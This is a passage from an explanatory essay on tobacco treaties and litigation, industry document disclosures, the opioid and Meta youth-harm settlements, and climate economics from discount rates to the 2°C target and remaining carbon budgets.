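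The two studies also differ on where the treaty helped. Paraje and colleagues found that the poorest countries improved most, and that youth smoking in rich countries fell more slowly after ratification than before. The results may conflict partly because the studies measured different things, since a country can have fewer young smokers while its older smokers earn more and buy more cigarettes. For now, there is much stronger evidence that taxes reduce smoking than that the treaty does.

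### Treaties in general

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises their team's 2022 synthesis of 224 studies on the measurable effects of treaties in six policy areas. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their members intended. Outside those areas, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, which is discouraging for the Paris Agreement because it relies on reporting. Treaties also seemed to have less effect when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because each compromise weakened the text.

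The synthesis combined studies that measured different things by converting each result into a score for how clearly it stood out from chance. These scores help show whether a kind of treaty has an effect, but not how much good it does. A treaty that nearly every country has joined is also hard to evaluate, as the tobacco studies found. Still, the ozone treaty's success fits the pattern, because it had unusually strong enforcement through trade.

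### Can a framework replace action?

Critics object that a framework convention lets governments look busy, since signing one requires little of them and negotiators can spend years on a text while domestic laws wait. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* lists two main drawbacks of treaties: talks may fail or produce an unworkable treaty, and the high costs come long before any benefit. Poirier and Hoffman doubt that future treaties outside trade and finance are worth the effort without enforcement.

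DeSombre, in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, replies that the two-stage design produced a stronger ozone agreement sooner than waiting until governments were ready for serious limits would have. The dates support this. Talks on binding controls were stuck at the end of 1984, so the alternative to the Vienna Convention was probably no treaty. When news of the ozone hole broke in May 1985, governments already had a procedure for adding a protocol, and they signed one 28 months later.

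The objection has more force for tobacco, because a country that taxes cigarettes or bans advertising keeps most of the health benefit whatever its neighbours do, so governments did not need a treaty to start. The convention has helped some of them since. Uruguay, for example, relied on it to defend its tobacco rules before an international tribunal. Smuggling is the part of the problem that countries have to tackle together, and the protocol on it did not come into force until 15 years after the convention was signed.

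## 1994 to 2026: internal documents, mass torts and settlements

The United States signed the tobacco convention in 2004 but has never ratified it. Lawsuits instead produced many of its national limits on cigarette marketing and most of what the public knows about tobacco companies' private research. The important suits were mass torts, in which many people or governments bring civil claims against the same defendants for the same kind of harm.

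### Forty years without paying a smoker

American smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, and for over 40 years the industry boasted that it had never lost a case, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. It did lose at trial in 1988, when a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the widower of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. An appeal court overturned the award, and the family eventually dropped the case.

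The companies defended themselves with two contradictory arguments, that nobody had proved cigarettes caused disease and that smokers were to blame for their illness because everyone knew the risk. Jurors tended to accept the second, especially after Congress required a warning on every packet from 1966. Smokers also had to prove that cigarettes had caused their own cancer, which statistics about other people could not show conclusively.

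The companies defeated many of the claims that got past these obstacles by making them too expensive to pursue. They refused to settle and contested every procedural step, so a claim could easily cost more to bring than it was worth. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R. J. Reynolds attributed the company's victories to making its opponents spend all their money.

### The files come out

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that was sorting Brown & Williamson's papers, secretly copied about 4,000 pages. The *New York Times* began reporting on the papers in May 1994, and someone mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher in San Francisco. In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer had written that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. A few weeks before the *Times* began its reports, the heads of seven tobacco companies had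 told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

That same month, on 23 May, Mississippi became the first state to sue the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers, as the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Background on the Philip Morris paper trail* records. The state had paid these bills through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans. Because the plaintiff was the state and not a smoker, the companies could not blame it for choosing to smoke.

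Suing over thousands of patients at once also made causation easier to prove. If smokers are 14 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, as Doll and Hill's figures imply, about 13 of every 14 lung cancers among smokers would not have occurred without smoking. A state that had treated 1,400 such patients could claim for about 1,300 of them without showing which patients' cancers were due to smoking.

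Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross sued in August 1994 and concentrated on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over internal documents. In July 1995 the judge ordered both sides to deposit everything they handed over at a warehouse near Minneapolis. *Role of Confidential Industry Documents* (1999), an account by a participant in the case, describes searching through research on tobacco beetles to find a few valuable documents. One was a handwritten note in which Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, proposed keeping sensitive papers at a laboratory in Cologne and destroying any letters sent to his home.

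The hardest fights were over attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep legal advice secret. In 1979 a Brown & Williamson lawyer had discussed how to handle scientific reports so that they would have some protection from discovery, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Once-Secret Files May Torch Tobacco Defense*. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, who were Minnesota's lawyers, write in *Decades of Deceit* that they responded that privilege covers legal advice, and that sending a laboratory result to a lawyer does not make it legal advice.

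The companies lost a dispute over nearly 40,000 of these papers in April 1998. By then they had produced more than 33 million pages, and in March the judge had ruled that the public could see them. Associated Press' *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data* (1998) reports that the companies had themselves asked for this. Minnesota's attorney general had called the request a public relations ploy but applauded the ruling.

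Minnesota's case settled on 8 May, after nearly four months of trial. The state got about $6 billion, an end to cigarette billboards and a public archive of the documents. The companies said they could not get a fair trial there. An R. J. Reynolds official spoke of a "loaded gun to its head", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tobacco Foes Win a Vast Memo Arsenal*.

The Minnesota settlement and the national one that followed led to the release of about 70 million pages of internal tobacco industry documents, according to an estimate in *Open doorway to truth*. The document warehouse closed in 2021, but the University of California has put most of the papers online.

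### From whether it harms to what the company knew

In a 1953 review, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, accepted much of the evidence against cigarettes. The review would have added little to medical knowledge, but it was useful in court as evidence about the company. A company can dispute a study of smokers indefinitely by demanding another study, but this is much harder when its own staff have already accepted the result.

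A tobacco company's defence that smokers knew the risk is weaker if the company spent money to keep them confused about it. Claims under laws against fraud and deceptive trading depend on whether the company misled people, so a state may be able to win without tracing any particular illness to the product. Juries can also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and can be many times the victim's loss.

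But an internal document can show what a company believed without showing that the belief was correct, and a damning memo may be one employee's opinion. Lawyers also pick the most damaging pages out of millions. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, a study based on the released files, acknowledges that it cannot establish whether the companies' lobbying changed the Institute's conclusions. It also lists drafts that the companies still withhold.

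The most complete legal use of the documents came in 2006, when Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major tobacco companies had conspired to mislead the public about smoking. The federal government had sued them in 1999 under a law written for organised crime. Kessler's decision ran to about 1,600 pages and ordered the companies to keep adding documents to the Minnesota archive, according to MPR News' *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (2006). It also banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and required the companies to publish corrections.

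The companies paid no damages for this. The government had asked for $280 billion of past profits, but an appeal court ruled in 2005 that the law did not allow it. Arguments over the wording of the corrections then delayed their publication in newspapers until November 2017, 63 years after the Frank Statement.

### DuPont and Exxon

DuPont began using PFOA, a chemical that hardly breaks down, to make Teflon in West Virginia in 1951. A farmer whose cattle were dying near one of its landfills hired the lawyer Rob Bilott, who sued in 1999 and obtained more than 110,000 pages through discovery. Nathaniel Rich described their contents in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2016. DuPont's researchers had found in 1961 that the chemical enlarged the livers of animals. In 1981 the company tested seven babies born to workers at the plant and found that two had eye defects. It knew by 1984 that PFOA was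 in local tap water, and in 1991 it set an internal safety limit of one part per billion. A nearby water supply contained three times that level, but the company did not tell the people drinking it.

The documents showed what DuPont knew, but nobody had good evidence of how the water had affected people's health. The 2004 settlement dealt with this unusually well. DuPont paid for three independent epidemiologists to study the area, and about 69,000 people gave blood samples and medical histories. The two sides agreed in advance that if the scientists found a probable link between PFOA and a disease, DuPont could not dispute in later cases that PFOA could cause it. If they found no probable link, residents could not sue over that disease.

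By 2012 the panel had found probable links with six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont and its spin-off Chemours settled about 3,500 claims for $671 million in 2017. In West Virginia, DuPont paid for the research but did not control it and had to accept the findings, whereas under Kehoe's rule the lead industry had run the research into its own product.

Journalists found most of Exxon's papers in 2015 without a court's help, in archives and through former employees. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the forecasts company scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with what then happened.

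- Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test.
- On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04, which matches the independent forecasts of the time.
- Their average skill score was 67% to 75%, where 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no change.

Exxon's scientists also estimated correctly that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, while the company's executives and advertisements were calling climate models too uncertain to act on. Exxon replies that its critics confuse an internal scientific discussion with a corporate secret. It has a point, because its scientists published some of the projections in journals. The paper shows that the company's public doubts about climate models did not come from any failure of its own models.

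So far these documents have been less useful in court than the tobacco files. New York sued Exxon, alleging that it misled investors about how it accounted for future climate rules, and lost in December 2019. Other governments are suing for climate damage itself, which requires them to connect a particular loss to particular emissions.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

In June 1997 the tobacco companies and a group of state attorneys general agreed a national deal worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. It needed an act of Congress because it included federal regulation of tobacco and some protection for the companies from future lawsuits. Senators kept raising the price. R. J. Reynolds came out against the bill in April 1998, two days after the industry lost its fight over the 40,000 Minnesota papers. *Pull Out...impact of Minnesota tobacco trial on national settlement* (Stawicki, 1998)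 reports that the law professor Richard Daynard thought the two events were connected. When Minnesota settled, Senator John McCain, the bill's sponsor, said the settlement improved the bill's chances, but the Senate killed it five weeks later.

The 46 states that had not already settled went back to the companies and signed the Master Settlement Agreement on 23 November 1998. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls it a much watered-down version of the earlier deal, but it was in effect national regulation. The four largest companies agreed to pay $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. They gave up billboards, cartoon characters, branded clothing and paid product placement in films. They also closed the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying body, and the research council that had grown out of the Frank Statement.

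Smokers paid for most of the settlement. On the day of the agreement, the two largest companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack. Americans were buying roughly 20 billion packs a year, so the increase came to about $9 billion a year, enough to cover the average yearly payment of $8.2 billion.

The price increase was probably also the most useful thing the settlement did for public health. It added around 20% to the price of a pack, which had been about $2.20. Economists usually find that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%, which implies a fall of 8%. Frank Sloan and Justin Trogdon estimated in 2004 that by 2002 the price rise had reduced smoking by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 or over 65, and by 5% among people aged 21 to 64. A tax could have had the same effect, and would have left Congress in control of the money.

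The marketing limits are harder to credit with reducing smoking. According to the Federal Trade Commission, cigarette companies' spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.2 billion in 2003. Most of the increase went on discounts, which offset part of the price rise. Truth, a youth campaign run by a foundation that the settlement created, did better. One evaluation credited it with about 22% of the fall in teenage smoking between 1999 and 2002.

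The states could spend the settlement money on anything they liked. According to the federal Government Accountability Office, they put 30% of what they received from 2000 to 2005 into health care, 23% into filling budget gaps and 3.5% into tobacco control.

The states also acquired a financial interest in cigarette sales. The yearly payments fall almost in proportion to the number of cigarettes sold, so a state due $400 million loses about $39 million if that number drops by a tenth. Several states borrowed against the future payments. New York raised $4.2 billion this way in 2003 and paid it into its general budget.

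That year an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about light cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, which it warned might cause it to miss its next payment to the states. More than 30 attorneys general, most of whom had recently sued the company, asked the court to reduce the bond. The judge did so, and Philip Morris won the appeal.

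The settlement also protected the companies from competition. Small manufacturers that had not signed owed nothing under it, so they could undercut the companies that had. If the signatories lost more than two percentage points of the market to such firms, their payments could fall by 3% for each further point. A state could avoid its share of the cut by passing and enforcing a law that made non-signatories put similar sums into escrow, so the states passed such laws. Cigarette wholesalers sued, arguing that companies with 98% of the market had set up a cartel with government help, but the courts let the arrangement stand.

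### Opioids and Canadian tobacco

Lawyers in the opioid cases had learned from this. States, cities and counties sued the companies that made, distributed and sold prescription painkillers, and won settlements of more than $50 billion from 2021. The largest, worth $26 billion, came from three distributors and Johnson & Johnson, and at least 85% of it must be spent on dealing with the epidemic. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a further $7.4 billion from Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and its owners, the Sackler family. That deal also requires Purdue to publish millions of internal documents.

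Earmarking the money helped, but the spending was still hard to trace. KFF Health News and its partners tried to follow the first $6 billion or so, which governments received in 2022 and 2023, and found no public account of about a third of it. The money also came late. American doctors' opioid prescribing peaked around 2012, and by the time the large settlements arrived, most opioid deaths involved illegal fentanyl, which none of these companies sold.

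Canada had a chance to do better than the American states had done on tobacco. In 2019 the Quebec Court of Appeal upheld an award of C$13.5 billion to smokers, and the three big tobacco companies immediately obtained protection from their creditors. This froze the award and the claims of all ten provinces, which together sought more than C$500 billion. *Perspective on Cancer Control*, written during the talks that followed, called them a "one-time, historic opportunity" to restructure the industry and reform its behaviour.

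Canada's provinces accepted a settlement of C$32.5 billion, which a court approved in March 2025. About C$24.7 billion goes to the provinces and territories, or 5% of what the provinces had claimed. About C$4.25 billion goes to the Quebec smokers and their heirs, and about C$1 billion to a new health foundation. The companies accepted hardly any new limits on how they sell cigarettes. They will pay much of the total out of future earnings over decades, so the provinces, like the American states, now have a financial interest in continued cigarette sales.

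### Social media and minors

The current wave of cases concerns whether Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube designed their platforms to make children use them compulsively. In the largest case, more than 40 state attorneys general alleged that Meta had built Facebook and Instagram this way, as EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports. They also accused it of misleading the public about the risks, much as states had accused cigarette companies. In an earlier ruling, which FindLaw reproduces, a federal judge held that the alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" fell readily within the states' consumer laws.

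Deception matters more here than it did with cigarettes because the evidence of harm is much weaker. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Averages can hide serious harm to a minority, and the study covered all screen use, but juries have no equivalent of Doll and Hill's study of doctors to rely on.

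The plaintiffs have done well even so.

- **March 2026:** a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Meta has appealed, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).
- **March to August 2026:** a New Mexico jury found thousands of violations by Meta, which brought a penalty of $375 million. In August the judge added $567 million to repair the damage to young people, and limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, as ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports.
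- **May 2026:** all four companies settled the first case by a school district. The next is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group.
- **August 2026:** Meta settled with most of the states, eight days into a trial in Oakland.
- **October and November 2026:** Meta and then Snap settled with two teenagers, which ended the second Los Angeles trial during jury selection (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

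A separate New Mexico penalty of $25 billion, from October, concerns privacy and hate speech, and Meta says it will appeal.

Under the August settlement, Meta will pay the states $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, and only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, stop sending them notifications during school hours, and check users' ages.

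This affects the product itself more than the tobacco settlement did. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) observes that a cigarette today is nearly identical to one from 1995, because the companies could raise the price instead. Most of Meta's users pay nothing, so it has no price to raise for them.

But Meta's algorithm still chooses what teenagers see unless they opt out, the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Meta's $18 billion settlement* (2026). Opt-outs have a poor record. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, cites internal Meta figures released through litigation: fewer than 2% of young users adopted some of the safety tools, and under 1% of those in the United States had parental supervision. The time limits should work better because they are on by default.

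| | Sum | Limits on the business | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tobacco, 1998 | $206 billion over 25 years, then more | Advertising and lobbying | States, with no conditions |
| US opioids, from 2021 | Over $50 billion | Promotion and suspicious orders | States and local governments, mostly for treatment and prevention |
| Canadian tobacco, 2025 | C$32.5 billion | Hardly any | Provinces, some smokers, a foundation |
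| Meta, 2026 | $12–17 billion over ten years | Time limits, notifications, age checks | States, partly earmarked |

### Are lawsuits a good way to govern?

The strongest argument for litigation is that it brings out information. Lawsuits extracted 70 million pages from the cigarette companies, far more than any regulator or journalist had obtained, and even a leak of 4,000 pages caused a sensation. A court can compel answers under oath without the support of a legislative majority.

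Settlements limit what the public learns, because a case that ends early leaves evidence unheard. Minnesota held out for publication of the tobacco industry's files, but most plaintiffs don't make that demand. Meta admitted no wrongdoing in its settlement over teen social media use (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). An independent auditor will see the company's raw data and internal messages, but its reports will apparently be confidential, so parents won't see them.

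Litigation can also discourage companies from looking for harm. If companies lose trials because of their internal research, the easiest precaution is to do less of it, or to give it to their lawyers, as Brown & Williamson considered doing in 1979. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can count the studies that companies never ran.

It is also reasonable to argue that courts can act when legislatures are stuck. Congress failed to pass a tobacco law in 1998, and two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration had no power over cigarettes. The agency did not get that power until 2009. For about a decade, much of the national tobacco regulation that existed was in the settlement. *Meta settlement marks latest state success, independent of US government* (Wilts, Vasant and colleagues, 2026) presents the Meta deal as part of the same pattern, in which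 states act against large companies while the federal government stays out.

Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, agrees that inaction in Congress is the cause but thinks the settlements are a dangerous remedy. Keller argues that the US constitution's protection of free speech would block many of their rules if a legislature passed them, so settling privately lets officials get what they could not lawfully order. The people affected, including children, have no real opportunity to object. Lawfare raises a related concern that the age checks threaten anonymous speech because they require information about every user.

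Keller is especially troubled by the conditional payments. TikTok will pay Alabama $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle, so Alabama's officials now have a financial reason to want their colleagues to settle. She could find no precedent for Meta's version, in which a company pays states extra for imposing rules on its competitors. The tobacco settlement comes close, though, because it cut payments to states that failed to legislate against the signatories' competitors.

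Deterrence is the weakest part of the case. For lawsuits to make a company pay for all the harm it causes, every victim would have to sue, and hardly any do. In 2002 a Los Angeles jury calculated that only one in 28,000 Californians with a tobacco-related disease ever sued. It therefore multiplied a typical award of $1 million by 28,000 and ordered Philip Morris to pay $28 billion to one woman, Betty Bullock. The judge cut this to $28 million, and after a retrial the award was $13.8 million. The jury's reasoning made economic sense, but courts generally won't punish a defendant for injuries to people who aren't part of the lawsuit.

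Settlement payments can also be small relative to a company's profits. Meta's guaranteed payment comes to $1.2 billion a year, about 2% of its 2024 profit of $62 billion. The required product changes may cost Meta more if teenagers spend less time looking at advertisements.

Outcomes are uneven too. If New Mexico's two awards over harm to children stand, Meta will owe the state about $440 per resident, roughly ten times what the settling states are guaranteed. New Mexico's attorney general considers the settlement weaker than what his state won in court, according to Fortune (2026), although the judge's 90 hours a month works out at three hours a day. Opioid plaintiffs also had uneven results. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for causing a public nuisance (interfering with a right that everyone shares), but the state's highest court threw out the award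 two years later.

Courts award compensation only when a victim is already ill or has lost money, the defendant still exists and can pay, and the harm can be traced to that defendant. Cigarette lawsuits met all three conditions, and it still took 44 years to get from the first suit to the Master Settlement Agreement. Antibiotic resistance usually fails the third condition, because a patient with an untreatable infection can seldom find out which farm or hospital the resistant strain developed in.

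## Climate change since 1988: pricing future damage, temperature targets and carbon budgets

A government deciding how fast to cut carbon dioxide emissions has to price harm that lies mostly in the future, much of it to people who aren't born yet, whereas a court prices harm that has already happened. How fast to cut became a political question in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun, and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Economists tried to calculate the best amount of warming, but governments chose a round number, 2°C, as their target and later added a lower one.

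### What a distant loss is worth today

If someone can earn 3% a year, £100 today becomes £103 next year, so an economist values £103 next year at £100 today. The 3% is the discount rate. At a discount rate of r, a loss t years away is valued today at the loss divided by (1 + r)^t. Over a century, small differences in the rate have large effects. If climate change will do $1 trillion of damage in 100 years, that damage is valued today at about $52 billion at a rate of 3%, and about $370 billion at 1%.

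| Discount rate | Value today of that damage |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | $249 billion |
| 2% | $138 billion |
| 4.3% | $15 billion |
| 7% | $1.2 billion |

At a discount rate of 1.4%, a government should be willing to spend up to $249 billion now to prevent the damage, but at 4.3% it should spend no more than $15 billion.

Climate economists usually build the rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

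r = δ + ηg

- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the percentage by which we count people's welfare for less with each year that passes before they enjoy it.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

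The formula separates two reasons for discounting. We may care less about future people simply because they live later, or we may think they will need the money less because they will be richer.

### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 the British government published a review by the economist Nicholas Stern that called for large and immediate emission cuts. It estimated that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5%, and possibly 20%, of world output every year. Stern's preferred discount rate was 1.4%, according to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019). He reached this rate by setting δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3%. Stern saw no ethical reason to give people's welfare less weight because they are born later, and included the 0.1% only to account for the chance that humanity dies out.

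William Nordhaus, co-author of the cost estimates for Kyoto, had been modelling the economics of climate change since the 1970s. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) replied that the discount rate should match what investments actually earn. If they earn 5% and consumption grows by 2% a year, an η of 1 implies a δ of 3%. In later work he used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which give a discount rate of 4.3% if consumption grows by 1.4% a year.

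The case for using market returns to discount future damage is that $15 billion invested at 4.3% would grow to $1 trillion in a century, enough to pay for $1 trillion of damage. Spending more than $15 billion now to prevent that damage would therefore leave our descendants worse off than investing the money for them. But this holds only if somebody makes the investment, nobody spends it for 100 years, and the proceeds go to the people who suffer the damage, and no government has set up a fund to do this.

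Nordhaus ran his own model three times to see how much of Stern's conclusion came from the discount rate.

| Run | δ | η | Best carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's usual assumptions | 3%, slowly falling | 1 | $17 |
| Stern's δ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| Stern's δ, with η adjusted to fit market returns | 0.1% | 2.25 | $20 |

On the usual assumptions, the best policy was to cut emissions by 6% at once and by 25% by 2100. With Stern's δ, which gives future people almost the same weight as people today, it was to cut them by half by 2015. The third run also treated future people almost as equals, but it produced a low carbon price because it used a high η. A high η means that poorer people today should not give up much for richer people later. Accepting Stern's view about future people therefore does not settle the argument, since η matters as much as δ.

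Nordhaus also tried to show that Stern's assumptions have absurd results. He supposed that a quirk of the climate would make world output 0.01% lower in every year from 2200 onwards. Stern's assumptions would justify paying about $7 trillion today, or 15% of a year's world consumption, to remove it. The Stern Review itself expected consumption per person to rise from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, so the people paying would be far poorer than the people they were helping.

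Defenders of a low rate reply that some of the worst damage will fall on people who are still poor, even if people are richer on average. They also argue that growth is not guaranteed, since severe enough warming could make future generations poorer than we are. In that case g would be negative, and the formula would support spending more now.

### Small chances of catastrophe

In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but argued that economists on both sides are much less sure of the right rate than they admit. That uncertainty favours earlier action. If 1.4% and 4.3% are equally likely to be right, the trillion dollars of damage is worth the average of $249 billion and $15 billion, which is $132 billion. A single rate of about 2% gives the same value, and that is well below the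 2.85% midpoint of the two rates. The lowest plausible rate has more influence on the average the further ahead the damage is.

His better-known argument is about catastrophe. If each step up in severity makes a disaster 10 times worse but 20 times less likely, each step adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total stays finite. If each step is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call the second pattern a fat tail.

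In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) argued that climate change has a fat tail because past data are too limited to rule out extreme outcomes. He roughly guessed that warming had a 5% chance of eventually exceeding 10°C. His "dismal theorem" holds that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss is infinite. Cost-benefit analysis then fails, and the choice of discount rate hardly matters.

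Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions about uncertainty and risk aversion. One is that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, this implies that society should give up nearly everything to remove a tiny chance of extinction. No society treats the risk of an asteroid strike that way, and none could spend nearly everything on each of several possible catastrophes. Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, a fat tail need not justify stricter policy than a thin one.

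Weitzman (2011) replied that he cared much more about the basic idea than about the formal theorem. The idea is that sensible policy depends heavily on how bad things could get, not only on the most likely outcome, and the objections weaken it much less than they weaken the theorem. The IPCC narrowed its likely range of warming in 2021, which makes 10°C look more remote, but warming well above the central estimate is still possible.

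### Which rates are in use

Economists have since moved closer to Stern. In 2018 Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of about 200 experts on discounting. Their median long-run rate was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. The most common answer for δ was zero, close to what Stern had wanted.

These views, along with newer science, change the results of Nordhaus's model. In a 2008 book, he estimated that the best path would let the world warm by about 3.5°C by around 2200. In 2020, Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated the model's climate science, damage estimates and discounting, and found that keeping warming below 2°C could be the economically best policy.

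Official rates vary more, and they can change after an election, which makes the resulting damage estimates a poor basis for a treaty. The British Treasury's schedule starts at 3.5% and falls to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75. At those rates, the trillion dollars of damage is worth $51 billion today. American regulators used 3% and 7% for two decades. In 2023 the EPA adopted a central rate of 2% and put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $190. The Trump administration brought back the older rates in 2025 and told agencies to stop putting a price on carbon damage wherever the law allowed.

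### How 2°C became the limit

Near the end of the 2006 paper, Nordhaus argued that for anyone who wanted to prevent dangerous warming, limiting it directly would be more honest and efficient than using an artificially low discount rate. European governments had adopted such a limit ten years earlier, using a number that originally came from him.

Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, trace the 2°C target to a remark in Nordhaus's 1975 and 1977 papers. As a first approximation, he suggested keeping the climate within its range over the past several hundred thousand years, which warming of 2 or 3°C would exceed. He gave no data for this suggestion and called his method "deeply unsatisfactory". In 2010 he told one of the two researchers that he had forgotten about the remark.

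The 2°C limit reappeared in 1990, when an international advisory group said the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly beyond it. In 1995 a German government advisory council reached the same figure. It took the highest average temperature of roughly the last 800,000 years, 16.1°C, and added half a degree of tolerance, which gave a limit of 16.6°C. The average was then 15.3°C, which left room for 1.3°C of further warming. The world had already warmed by 0.7°C since before industrialisation, so the limit on total warming was 2°C.

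The council's scientists persuaded Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, and European Union ministers adopted the limit in 1996. G8 leaders recognised it in 2009, as did the accord from that year's failed climate conference in Copenhagen. Members of the climate convention formally adopted it in Cancún in 2010.

The Copenhagen accord wrongly refers to 2°C as "the scientific view". Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues wrote in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2015) that no scientific assessment had ever recommended or defended a particular target, and they found no evidence of a single global threshold at 2°C. Very hot days, for example, become about six times as common with 1°C of warming and more than 20 times as common with 2°C, so the harm is already large below the limit. A widely cited history, quoted in NRDC's *An Argument of Degree*, observes that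 policy makers have treated the target as a scientific result, while scientists have treated it as a political issue.

Small island states had pressed for a 1.5°C limit since before Copenhagen, because they expected that some of them would not survive the sea-level rise from 2°C of warming. By 2015, more than 100 countries supported them. That year's Paris Agreement committed its members to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Knutti and colleagues thought the debate about 1.5°C had little connection to what countries were doing.

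### From a temperature to a carbon budget

Scientists can make a temperature limit more practical by converting it into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that the world can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying below the limit. They can do this because warming from carbon dioxide rises almost in proportion to the total ever emitted, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans also become less able to absorb carbon and heat, and these effects roughly cancel out.

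Warming therefore accumulates and does not decay, even though some of the gas leaves the atmosphere. The final temperature does not depend on where or when anyone emits a tonne. Knutti and colleagues point out that emissions must fall to nearly zero to stay within any temperature limit, because warming continues until they do.

The remaining budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C takes four steps to calculate.

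1. Human activity had warmed the world by an average of 1.24°C over the years 2016 to 2025, which leaves 0.26°C.
2. Other pollutants will probably add 0.10°C, partly because cutting sulphur also removes particles that cool the planet. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide.
3. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 0.16°C corresponds to about 356 billion tonnes.
4. This counts from the middle of the decade. The world emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and scientists subtract another 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost. The remainder is 136 billion tonnes.

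Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes, and the small difference is presumably due to rounding. At last year's emissions rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, the budget will run out in 2029.

The remaining carbon budget is less certain than the precise figure makes it look. At the start of 2026, the budget for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C was only 30 billion tonnes, and it has probably been used up by now. An error of 0.1°C in the estimate of current warming would change the budget by about 220 billion tonnes, more than its entire size. Faster or slower cuts in methane and other pollutants could change it by about 200 billion tonnes.

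Revisions can therefore change the budget as much as emissions do. Climate Change Tracker's estimate was the same a year earlier, at 130 billion tonnes, because scientists found that human-caused warming had risen less than they expected, which almost offset a year of emissions. Earlier revisions lowered the budget. Between 2020 and the start of 2026, it fell by about 370 billion tonnes, although the world emitted only about 250 billion. In November 2026, Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put it at 150 billion, higher than the earlier 130 billion because the methods differ.

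These errors matter less for higher limits. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026) gives a remaining budget of 1,055 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 2°C, or about 25 years of current emissions. A revision of 200 billion tonnes would change that by about five years, but some budget would remain either way.

### What the limits organised

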